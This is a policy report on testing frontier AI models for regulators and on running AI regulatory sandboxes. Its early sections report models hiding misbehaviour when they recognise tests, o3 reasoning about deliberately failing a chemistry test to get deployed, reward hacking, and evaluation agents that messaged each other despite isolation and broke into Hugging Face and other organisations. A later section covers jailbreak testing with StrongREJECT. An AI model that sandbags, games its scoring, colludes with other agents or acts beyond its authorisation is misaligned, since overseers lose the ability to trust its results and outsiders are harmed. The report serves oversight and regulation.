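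Elicitation assumes that the model is trying, which is less certain when it recognises a test.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly breaking a rule, in more than 180 test environments. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The same training reduced the rate for the smaller o4-mini from 8.7% to 0.3%.

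This result looks excellent, but some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests rather than from better behaviour, and the researchers could not say how much. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more convinced of this, and more common when they made them less convinced.

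In one scenario, o3 came across a document stating that its developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50% on a chemistry test. In its reasoning, o3 concluded that it should get some answers wrong on purpose. This should worry anyone who writes capability thresholds, because a published threshold that blocks release gives any model that tries to get released the same reason to underperform.

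A small calculation shows the size of the possible error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but in only 0.5% of cases that it takes for tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The testers will then measure a rate of 1.4%:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The rate estimated from the tests is less than a third of the true rate, and more tests of the same kind will only make the testers more confident in the wrong number.

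Developers have since reported the same problem in newer models. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's testing, that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of tests. In early 2026, Apollo found so much evaluation awareness in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo was right not to give a favourable verdict, but a regulator working to a release deadline would have had to decide without one.

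Testers can use more realistic tests, such as ones built from records of real use, which are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Those with access to the model's internal state can also look for the patterns that go with recognising a test and suppress them. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more, but no more than the company's earlier models. This suggests that, in this case, awareness of being tested was hiding some misbehaviour but not a disastrous amount. The method works only if testers find the right patterns. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning, but that reveals awareness only when the model writes it down.

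### Cheating and how to score it

Models also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gave examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, o3 was asked to make a program run faster, but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's attempts at one group of machine-learning research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger and more varied group.

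A scoring program that checks only the final result will count such an attempt as a success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that older methods would check whether an agent had booked the right flight, but could miss a huge mistake it made on the way. Testers can find both problems by reading the record of each step. That takes a lot of work when an attempt runs to millions of tokens, so they often have another AI model read it first, and then have to check that model as well.

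After testers find that a model has cheated, they still have to decide how to score it. This matters a great deal for METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differed because of this one scoring decision, and it did not consider the figures robust.

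A model's test score can depend on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves eight honestly, fails eight, and passes four by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the four count as passes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if they are excluded.

| How testers score the four cheats | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
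| As failures | 8 of 20, or 40% | Under 16 hours |
| Leaving them out | 8 of 16, or 50% | 16 hours |
| As successes | 12 of 20, or 60% | Over 16 hours |

If the law required extra safeguards for models with a horizon of 16 hours or more, the developer could avoid them under the first method but not under the other two. None of the three is simply correct. Counting cheats as failures is reasonable for a company that wants to know how much useful work it will get from the model. It is too lenient for a regulator concerned with danger, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. Perhaps the best approach is to close the loophole and run those attempts again. When there is no time for that, a regulator should ask for all three figures and the number of cheats, since frequent cheating is itself a reason for concern.

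### Faulty and outgrown tests

Some test questions are wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because a model can gain much more from one than it loses from the other.

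FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had similar faults. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Both organisations found the faults themselves and disclosed them publicly, but by then people had long been using the scores to compare models. If a statute had set a pass mark on one of these tests, developers would have had to meet it on the faulty version until the law was changed.

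The errors were found partly because outsiders could inspect the questions or at least dispute the scores. Outsiders cannot check the NSA's classified benchmark this way, and the 42% error rate in a test written by expert mathematicians suggests how many errors one agency working alone could miss.

Even an error-free test stops being useful once most new models pass it. On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, no model succeeded before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had outgrown AISI's test environments by May 2026 and had moved so far from earlier trends that reliable forecasts became difficult. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

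When several models get close to full marks, a regulator can no longer tell which is the most dangerous, or how far any of them is above the threshold. AISI plans to build harder networks with active monitoring and people or software responding to the attack. Such environments take time to build, and models now seem to outgrow them within months. A regulator that relies on tests therefore needs a budget for writing new ones every year. It should probably also decide in advance to treat a model with full marks as above the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise.

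### From a score to harm

Even an accurate score on a good test doesn't establish what would happen outside the test. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated networks with no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had got inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

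Low scores can mislead in the same way. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a network meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part and never reached the industrial part, so the result was weak evidence of what it could do there. A regulator who saw only "failed the industrial test" would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A newer version passed within about a month.

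The gap is wider for biological weapons, because making them requires physical work in a laboratory. Models score well on written biology tests. According to Computer Weekly's account of AISI's trends report, some systems outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, examined whether this knowledge helps beginners with laboratory work.

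The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models or only the ordinary internet. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from genetic material. The main measure was how many people completed the core of the process. About four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with about five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference.

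This is the best evidence so far that high scores on written tests do not translate directly into ability in a laboratory. But it does not prove that the models gave no help, because only about nine people finished in total. By a rough calculation, even if the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

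In the secondary results, however, the group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the data, their best estimate was that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot, but most likely helped moderately.

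The trial's results also may not apply to other people or later models. Its participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might use a model differently. Much more capable models have come out since the summer of 2025, and no one has published results from a similar trial of them. A laboratory trial comes much closer to measuring what regulators need to know than a written test, which measures the wrong thing. But a written test takes days, while a trial takes so long that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. A sensible compromise might be to use written tests to decide about each model, and to run a laboratory trial every year or so to check how much the written scores mean.

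### When testing causes harm

Tests can give wrong results, and in 2026 tests of hacking ability also harmed outsiders.

From 11 to 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and moved to contain them. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

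METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the breach was a side effect of the same tendency to look for shortcuts that spoils test scores, but this time the agents looked for one in another company's systems. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had gone public. To stop an attack, a tester has to monitor closely enough to notice it as it happens.

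OpenAI paused training intended for its next releases for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. On 9 October a new AI task force under President Trump said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

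There have been other cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April. In September Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and accessed files, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports.

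Tests run by government bodies can be unsafe too. AISI gave agents live internet access in 122 runs of tasks that involved looking for security weaknesses. On 4 August 2026 it reported 19 unauthorised actions, or about one for every six runs, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. The figures are useful evidence of how that model behaves, and AISI deserves credit for publishing them.

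Test accuracy can conflict with safety. Cutting a model off from the internet protects outsiders, but it makes the test less realistic and gives the model a clue that it is being tested. Connecting it to real systems improves the evidence but puts other people's property at risk. For hacking tests, the regulator should usually accept the less accurate result, because a better one does not justify harm such as a break-in at a hospital. A good simulated internet can recover some of the realism.

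A regulator that requires dangerous tests should also set rules for how to run them. Testers should have to show before they start that the test environment is isolated, have someone monitor the test who can stop it, and immediately tell anyone outside the test who is affected. Drug regulators have long had similar rules for trials on people. AI testing laws have focused much more on what developers must test than on who might get hurt during the test.

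### Who is left to check

Most of the remedies above need skilled testers with time, access to the model and freedom to publish. The US government's own testers are short of all of these.

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

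Critics fear the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. A larger budget would help with elicitation and new tests, but would do little for public trust if nobody outside the government saw the results.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the centre was expected to keep testing models internally. The Associated Press confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House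 had also decided not to publish the new framework for evaluating models, and had shared the details only with participating companies.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected on 30 June and asked the White House to let the centre publish as far as possible. He wrote that the centre had published research on serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that developers and businesses could use this research to avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests.

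Keeping some results secret can be reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding everything. AISI published its number of attempts, token budgets, completion rates and main caveats for Mythos Preview without giving attackers instructions. Outsiders need at least that much information to check for any of the errors described above.

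CAISI still has access to models before release. In May 2026 it announced voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, were continuing under updated terms (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Developers are also inviting in private evaluators, but can limit their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that this leaves the role of government testing unclear.

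### The dispute over British access

AISI has more money and still publishes, but it depends on American companies for the models. In September 2026 many news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them. Nearly all of these reports go back to one Politico article from 24 September. According to CNA, which carried the Reuters version, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, both unnamed.

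Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official explained that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official, also anonymous, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, which provides some independent support. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

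The best on-the-record evidence is a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. It confirms that AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, an important model that came out on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that de Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter does not show that the White House was the reason AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. The Astra test doesn't disprove the report either, since the request was to wait for an American review rather than to refuse AISI altogether.

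The Trump administration soon reversed the restriction, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that the government had been working with the US to retain AISI's access to the most powerful models before release, and that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

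## How to run a regulatory sandbox

A regulator that runs a sandbox sees the product in use, so it relies less on test scores to predict how the product will affect people. But it has to organise a trial that may involve members of the public. It must decide what the trial should find out, which firms may join, how many people they may expose to the product, which rules to relax, and when to stop.

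The EU now has common rules for running AI regulatory sandboxes. The European Commission published a draft in December 2025 and adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. Earlier in 2026, member states had to design their sandboxes without common rules, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) noted.

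The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to OKdiario's *El día 2 la UE prohíbe las apps que desnudan con IA* (2026), six days before the original deadline. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to 2 December 2027.

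The draft implementing regulation gives authorities three months to answer an application. A firm that applies on 2 August 2027 might not hear back until 2 November, a month before it has to comply with the Act. A government that wants its sandbox to help firms prepare should open it well before August.

### Defining the question

A sandbox should start from a question that the regulator cannot answer by reading the law or running an ordinary test. According to Buscemi and colleagues, the OECD considers sandboxes most useful where the rules are uncertain, the potential for innovation is high, and the regulator can learn things from a live trial that it could not learn from a consultation or an ordinary pilot project.

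A regulator can test the accuracy of a program that ranks job applicants by running it on old applications. But the AI Act also requires human oversight of such systems, and the regulator has to observe recruiters at work to learn whether they still use their own judgement after seeing the ranking. If they almost always pick the top-ranked applicant, the regulator can tell the firm to make changes, such as hiding the ranking until the recruiter has read the applications.

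A sandbox with a narrow question gets a clear answer, but that answer may help only a few firms. Spain set up its sandbox to study a much broader question, how firms could meet the EU AI Act's planned requirements for high-risk systems. The government created it through Royal Decree 817/2023 in November 2023, before the EU had finished the Act. Starting early gave Spain time to write guidance, but it had to base the decree on a draft of the law.

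### Choosing participants

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the draft of the common rules, let a firm apply only with a system that was not yet on the market or was about to change substantially. The final rules keep this condition, according to the Greek news site newmoney's *ΕΕ*. Under the draft, authorities would then consider whether the firm needed a sandbox, how much the regulator would learn, how the project would benefit the public, how mature and economically viable it was, and how innovative the system was. According to the final regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, a system can also count as innovative because of a new way of complying with the law or protecting people's rights.

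These criteria often conflict. Results from an early prototype may not apply to the product that people eventually use, but the developer of a nearly finished product will resist expensive changes. Firms with the best lawyers will probably write the best applications, even though they need a sandbox least.

Small and medium-sized firms get priority and normally pay nothing. Authorities may charge larger firms what their place actually costs. This helps the firms that can least afford legal advice, but the public pays for most sandbox places, so there won't be many. Regulators should therefore probably prefer a product that raises a question many other firms share, even if another applicant has a better product.

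Admission also gives a firm a commercial advantage, because the firm gets advice from the authority that will later supervise its competitors. The EU rules therefore require common criteria and allow rejected firms to appeal. Publishing what participants learned reduces the advantage further.

The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that uneven resources among authorities could also lead firms to deliberately choose less strict sandboxes. Under the recitals of the final regulation, authorities should use common templates and depart from them only where strictly necessary. This makes the paperwork similar, but authorities with fewer specialists will still question firms less rigorously.

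Spain announced the first participants in its sandbox in April 2025. It chose 12 high-risk systems from fields that included employment, biometrics and essential services. Twelve systems are enough to find out which requirements confuse developers, but too few to estimate how often systems in any one field would fail to meet them.

### Setting the limits

The firm and the authority next agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan must contain at least a timeline with an end date, the project's aims, and the legal requirements it covers. It must also state whether the system processes personal data and, where the project needs them, set out safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents.

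The number of users is the hardest limit to set. If a trial produces no serious harm in *n* independent cases, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, it therefore needs about 3,000 cases without harm:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If the true rate of harm is one in a thousand, a trial of 3,000 cases will harm about three people. More generally, a trial large enough to rule out a certain rate of harm will cause about three cases of it if the product is that dangerous. A regulator may accept this if the harm is a late refund, but if it is a death, someone has to catch the mistakes before they take effect.

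Utah took this approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under an agreement that became public in January 2026, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can renew that class without them. If they find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1.2%. But at a rate of 1%, 100,000 renewals would still include about 1,000 serious errors. Doctors should therefore keep checking a sample after the first 250.

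A short trial limits how many people the product can harm and stops firms from building a business on a temporary exemption. But it misses slow effects, since an employer may need a year to find out whether the people the ranking program favoured were good at the job. The draft EU rules tie the length of a trial to the authority's capacity, the trial's complexity, and the number of legal requirements it covers. A regulator could start with a short period and extend it only if the firm has delivered the evidence it promised.

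Article 59 of the AI Act lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, transport or energy. They can do this only if anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate for the task. The firm must keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment, ensure that processing it does not lead to decisions about the people concerned, and delete it afterwards. A hospital could use old patient records to develop a system that detects a rare disease, but a company could not use old job applications to build a commercial hiring tool.

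### Deciding on legal relief

Legal relief attracts firms and lets a regulator observe a product that the law would otherwise forbid. It may also take a protection away from the people in the trial. Governments have offered very different amounts of relief.

In its advisory form, the UK's AI Growth Lab helps firms work out how existing rules apply to their products, without changing those rules. When the government proposed the lab in October 2025, it also wanted to relax individual rules for a limited time. Advice is quicker to offer than an exemption from a rule, and it leaves the public's protections in place. It is enough when a firm has misunderstood the law or when two regulators have told it different things. If a rule prohibits the product, the firm can only change the product or abandon it.

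Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, runs sandboxes for medical AI that include supervised clinical use. Its AI Airlock, which began in 2024, has studied, among other problems, how to detect statements that a language model has invented in a medical report. Unlike a test on stored scans, supervised use can show whether clinicians notice such a mistake. But a product that does well while a specialist watches closely may do badly on a busy ward at night.

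The AI Act mainly offers relief from penalties, by protecting participants from fines if they act in good faith. Under Article 57, this protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the sandbox and gave guidance. A firm advised only by the AI authority could therefore still be fined for misusing personal data.

Participants also remain liable for any damage to third parties. Suppose the ranking program marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, and so rejects many women who took maternity leave. The AI authority cannot fine a developer that followed the plan in good faith, but the women can still seek compensation under the ordinary rules on liability and discrimination. This liability gives firms some reason to be careful. It may also keep small firms out, because one successful claim could cost them more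 than the fine they avoided.

Buscemi and colleagues write that authorities may let participants meet some duties, such as those on documentation, in stages, provided that fundamental rights are not at risk. The Act gives authorities some discretion in applying the law to a sandbox project, but no general power to waive it. Protection from fines does little for makers of high-risk systems until their duties start to apply. Spain's first participants had no such duties yet, so they joined mainly for advice.

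Utah negotiates regulatory relief with each company. Under a 2024 state law, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to reduce a company's fines or give it time to correct a violation before imposing any penalty. ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers, got 30 days to correct violations. The state can fit each agreement to the product's risks, but every agreement takes weeks of expert work, and a company with experienced lawyers may get better terms than its competitors. Utah also cannot waive federal law.

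#### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would offer much broader relief. Companies could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers from federal regulations that hold back their AI products. The agency responsible for each regulation would have 90 days to respond, and if it missed the deadline, the office could presume it had no objection. The office could also overrule an agency that refused. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

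Cruz argues that federal rules written before modern AI slow American companies in their competition with China. He also says a waiver would not be a free pass, since companies would have to describe their product's risks and how they would reduce them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that the bill would let the White House exempt AI companies from rules that protect the public, even when the agencies that know those rules best disagree.

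Cruz is right that some old rules make little sense for AI. For example, requiring a person to sign a form may serve no purpose if a machine does the work and keeps a better record. But the bill would not limit waivers to rules like this one, and an exemption that can last ten years is not much of a trial. The 90-day deadline has the same flaw as the one in the American AI Security Act, because the requests that are hardest to assess are the most likely to succeed by default. A better bill could keep the single application and the deadline, but leave the final decision to the agency and let a waiver expire unless the company publishes its results.

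### Trying the system on the public

A firm that mainly wants to try its product on real people may not need a sandbox, because Article 60 of the AI Act also allows real-world testing outside one.

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority agrees to the test as part of the sandbox plan | The market surveillance authority approves a testing plan; in some member states, 30 days without an answer count as approval |
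| Length | Set in the plan, and the authority can allow more than six months | Up to six months, with a possible extension of another six |
| Guidance | Throughout the project | No duty on the authority to advise the firm |
| Fines | None for a firm that follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No special protection |
| Written result | Exit report from the authority | The firm's own records |

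Testing outside a sandbox is probably faster, and the firm doesn't have to compete for a place. But the regulator learns less, and the plans an overworked authority finds hardest to judge are the most likely to be approved by default.

In both cases, the firm normally needs the informed consent of the people it tests the system on. Article 61 requires it to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how to refuse or leave. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. Tests for law enforcement can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Such tests must not harm the people involved, and the testers must delete those people's data afterwards.

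The firm must also be able to reverse or disregard what the system decides. For the ranking program, the employer has to keep every rejected application and be able to reconsider it. Applicants must be able to refuse to take part and still apply for the same job in the ordinary way, or their consent is not free. These protections make the evidence slightly worse, because people who agree to have a machine rank them may differ from those who refuse, and a recruiter who knows that every decision can be reversed may take less care.

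The Omnibus extended real-world testing from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. Article 60 originally allowed this testing only for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the Commission had proposed adding AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. The recitals of the implementing regulation allow tests of such products inside a sandbox if the authority for that sector takes part. Involving a second authority is worth the delay because a medical device with AI in it can hurt someone in ways that an AI authority may not foresee.

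### Running technical tests inside the sandbox

A sandbox can consist entirely of meetings about the law. Buscemi and colleagues call this a "core" sandbox and distinguish it from an "extended" one, in which experts also test the system for problems such as bias, errors and weak security. A regulator can run a core sandbox with its own staff, but for an extended one it has to hire technical experts or pay outside ones.

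*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the extended kind, in which several of the same researchers took part. The trial involved an assistant made by an Italian start-up. The assistant asks a company's staff questions in English, French or Italian and then writes a data protection impact assessment, a document that EU law requires before some risky uses of personal data. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates pilot sandboxes, acted as the authority. A research institute in Luxembourg tested the assistant, and EUSAIR's lawyers interpreted the results.

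The testers used StrongREJECT, a public set of attacks designed to persuade a model to break its rules. They also wrote their own test to compare how well the assistant completed the assessments in different languages and with different underlying models.

The first run of StrongREJECT showed that a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks worked. The start-up's product manager and developer added safeguards, the testers ran the attacks again, and the assistant resisted them better. The lawyers then assessed the remaining risk, and EUSAIR attached the test report to its exit report. Technical tests in a sandbox should work this way, because the firm fixed a weakness before launch and the authority has a record of both the problem and the improved result.

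The evidence for the improvement is weak, though, because the paper does not give the success rates and the testers appear to have used the same attacks both times. Suppose 60 of 300 attacks work at first, and only 10 work after the developer studies them and adds filters. If 45 of 300 new attacks would still work, most of the apparent improvement comes from filters that match the old attacks. An authority should therefore save some attacks for the second run.

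In these projects, the technical tester chooses the tests in consultation with the firm, and the authority can require a minimum set. Buscemi and colleagues see a conflict of interest, because a firm with influence over the choice can look good by leaving out tests it would fail. Their software helps authorities put together a set of tests and combine the results. It lists the chosen tests in the final report so that an authority can see what wasn't tested, but this only helps if the authority can recognise what is missing. It would be better for the authority to choose the tests for the most serious risks itself and let the firm suggest others.

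The software is also meant to keep a log for detecting later changes to results. The pilot did not use the log, and the testers ran both tests outside the software and imported the results. The pilot therefore showed that the reporting works, but not that an authority could detect tampering. The technical, legal and data protection experts also interpreted the same numbers differently, even though they all accepted them as correct. The plan should therefore state in advance who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

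Singapore uses sandboxes to develop tests. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox in 2023 to bring together model developers, companies that use the models, and specialist testers. In a follow-up pilot in 2025, the government-backed AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing companies. Participants often found that existing test data did not fit their products and had to make their own. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records needs to know which omissions would endanger a patient, and a general test of writing quality won't show that.

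Singapore's participants get no legal relief, as the IAPP noted. A bad result also has no direct legal consequence, so firms can be open about their failures, which is useful when nobody yet knows how to test a product. But they can also ignore what the testers find. An EU authority has more power over its participants, so they have more reason to hide problems from it.

### Stopping a trial

Under Article 57, an authority can suspend a trial or a firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can effectively reduce. It must then inform the AI Office. According to newmoney, the implementing regulation requires authorities to suspend a project if serious and irreparable risks emerge, and to give the AI Office their reasons without undue delay.

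These rules leave the authority to decide what counts as a significant risk after the firm has invested money and when the authority's own staff want the project to succeed. Agreeing on a number beforehand is easier. Suppose the ranking program is allowed to wrongly reject up to 1% of qualified applicants, and the plan stops the trial if reviewers find five wrongful rejections among the first 200. The trial then has about a 5% chance of stopping unnecessarily if the true rate is 1%, and about a 90% chance of stopping if the true rate is 4%.

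Stopping at three would catch a bad program more often, but it would also stop an acceptable one about a third of the time. The regulator should choose a low number if the harm is severe and a higher one if the firm can easily correct mistakes. A single death or serious injury should pause the trial until someone has found the cause.

A stopping rule also requires someone to count errors. If reviewers look only at the applicants the program accepted, they will never find a wrongful rejection. The plan should require them to check a random sample of all applicants, chosen by someone other than the firm.

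The trial also has to end safely for its users. If people depend on a product, such as a system that reminds them to take their medicine, switching it off overnight could hurt them. In December 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed on a recommendation for sandboxes in all sectors. It calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, and suggests that conditions for taking part could include an exit strategy for putting the product on the market (The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*). An exit strategy should also cover products that never reach the market.

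### Writing the exit report

A firm gets an exit report and, if it asks, written proof of the activities it successfully completed in the sandbox. It can use both as evidence in the conformity assessment.

The bodies that carry out or check this assessment should then speed it up "to a reasonable extent". But finishing a sandbox doesn't create a presumption that the system complies with the law, and the authority's report is not an approval. For example, an assessor could reasonably accept the authority's account of how recruiters used the ranking program instead of running a similar study, but still check the program's security in full if the sandbox didn't cover it.

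The drafters had good reason not to make the exit report a form of approval. If it worked as a permit, firms would seek out the most lenient authority, and authorities would be judging products they had helped to design. The disadvantage is that a small firm may spend a year in a sandbox and then have to answer many of the same questions again.

An exit report is most useful if it specifies the version of the system, the number and kind of people who used it, the tests the authority decided to leave out, and every incident. An assessor can tell what still needs checking from "Version 2.3 ranked 1,800 applicants for office jobs at four employers, and nobody tested it on manual jobs", but learns almost nothing from "The system performed well with recruiters". The report should also list the changes that would make its findings out of date, since the developer may replace the underlying language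 model a month later.

Authorities can publish an exit report only if the firm agrees. This rule makes firms more willing to share trade secrets and admit mistakes, but they will most want to withhold the reports that would teach other firms the most. An authority could admit only firms that agree to a short public summary of the legal question, the main findings and any serious incidents. The firms could still keep the technical details confidential.

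### Turning findings into rules

A sandbox with a dozen participants can affect a whole market only if other firms can use what the authority learned. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, says the results should be available to everyone who develops AI. Under Article 57, national authorities also send annual reports on their sandboxes to the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board.

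Spain has made the most use of its sandbox results so far. Its 12 participants worked through the requirements for high-risk systems with expert help and assessed their own systems against them. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that in December 2025 Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, published guidelines that drew on this experience. The 16 guides cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight, data and cybersecurity, and include checklists for firms to fill in. Companies that never applied to the sandbox can now see what the agency expects in, for example, a risk management file.

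The guides are not binding, and following them does not guarantee that a firm complies with the Act. They also describe the problems of 12 volunteer firms, which were probably better prepared than most. Spain will have to revise them as the EU finishes its technical standards. But they are free and reach far more companies than a sandbox could.

Findings can also lead to changes in the law, including new protections, even though the industry usually supports sandboxes in the hope of fewer rules. Utah's office studied mental health chatbots first, and its work led to a 2025 state law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' personal information.

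Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for the Council recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Authorities would use trials to find out which rules cause needless trouble, and legislators could then remove those rules. This could work well for rules that duplicate each other or assume that a person does the work. It is riskier for rules against rare harms, because a small trial will usually go well even without such rules. A regulator that relaxes a rule for a trial should therefore decide at the start what evidence would justify changing it for everyone, and restore the rule in full if the trial does not produce that evidence.

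## What sandboxes have been shown to achieve

Supporters say sandboxes help firms bring new products to market and help regulators write better rules. Most of the evidence comes from finance, especially the FCA's sandbox in the UK. We can learn a fair amount from it about the firms, but much less about the regulators and almost nothing about the customers.

### Funding for firms

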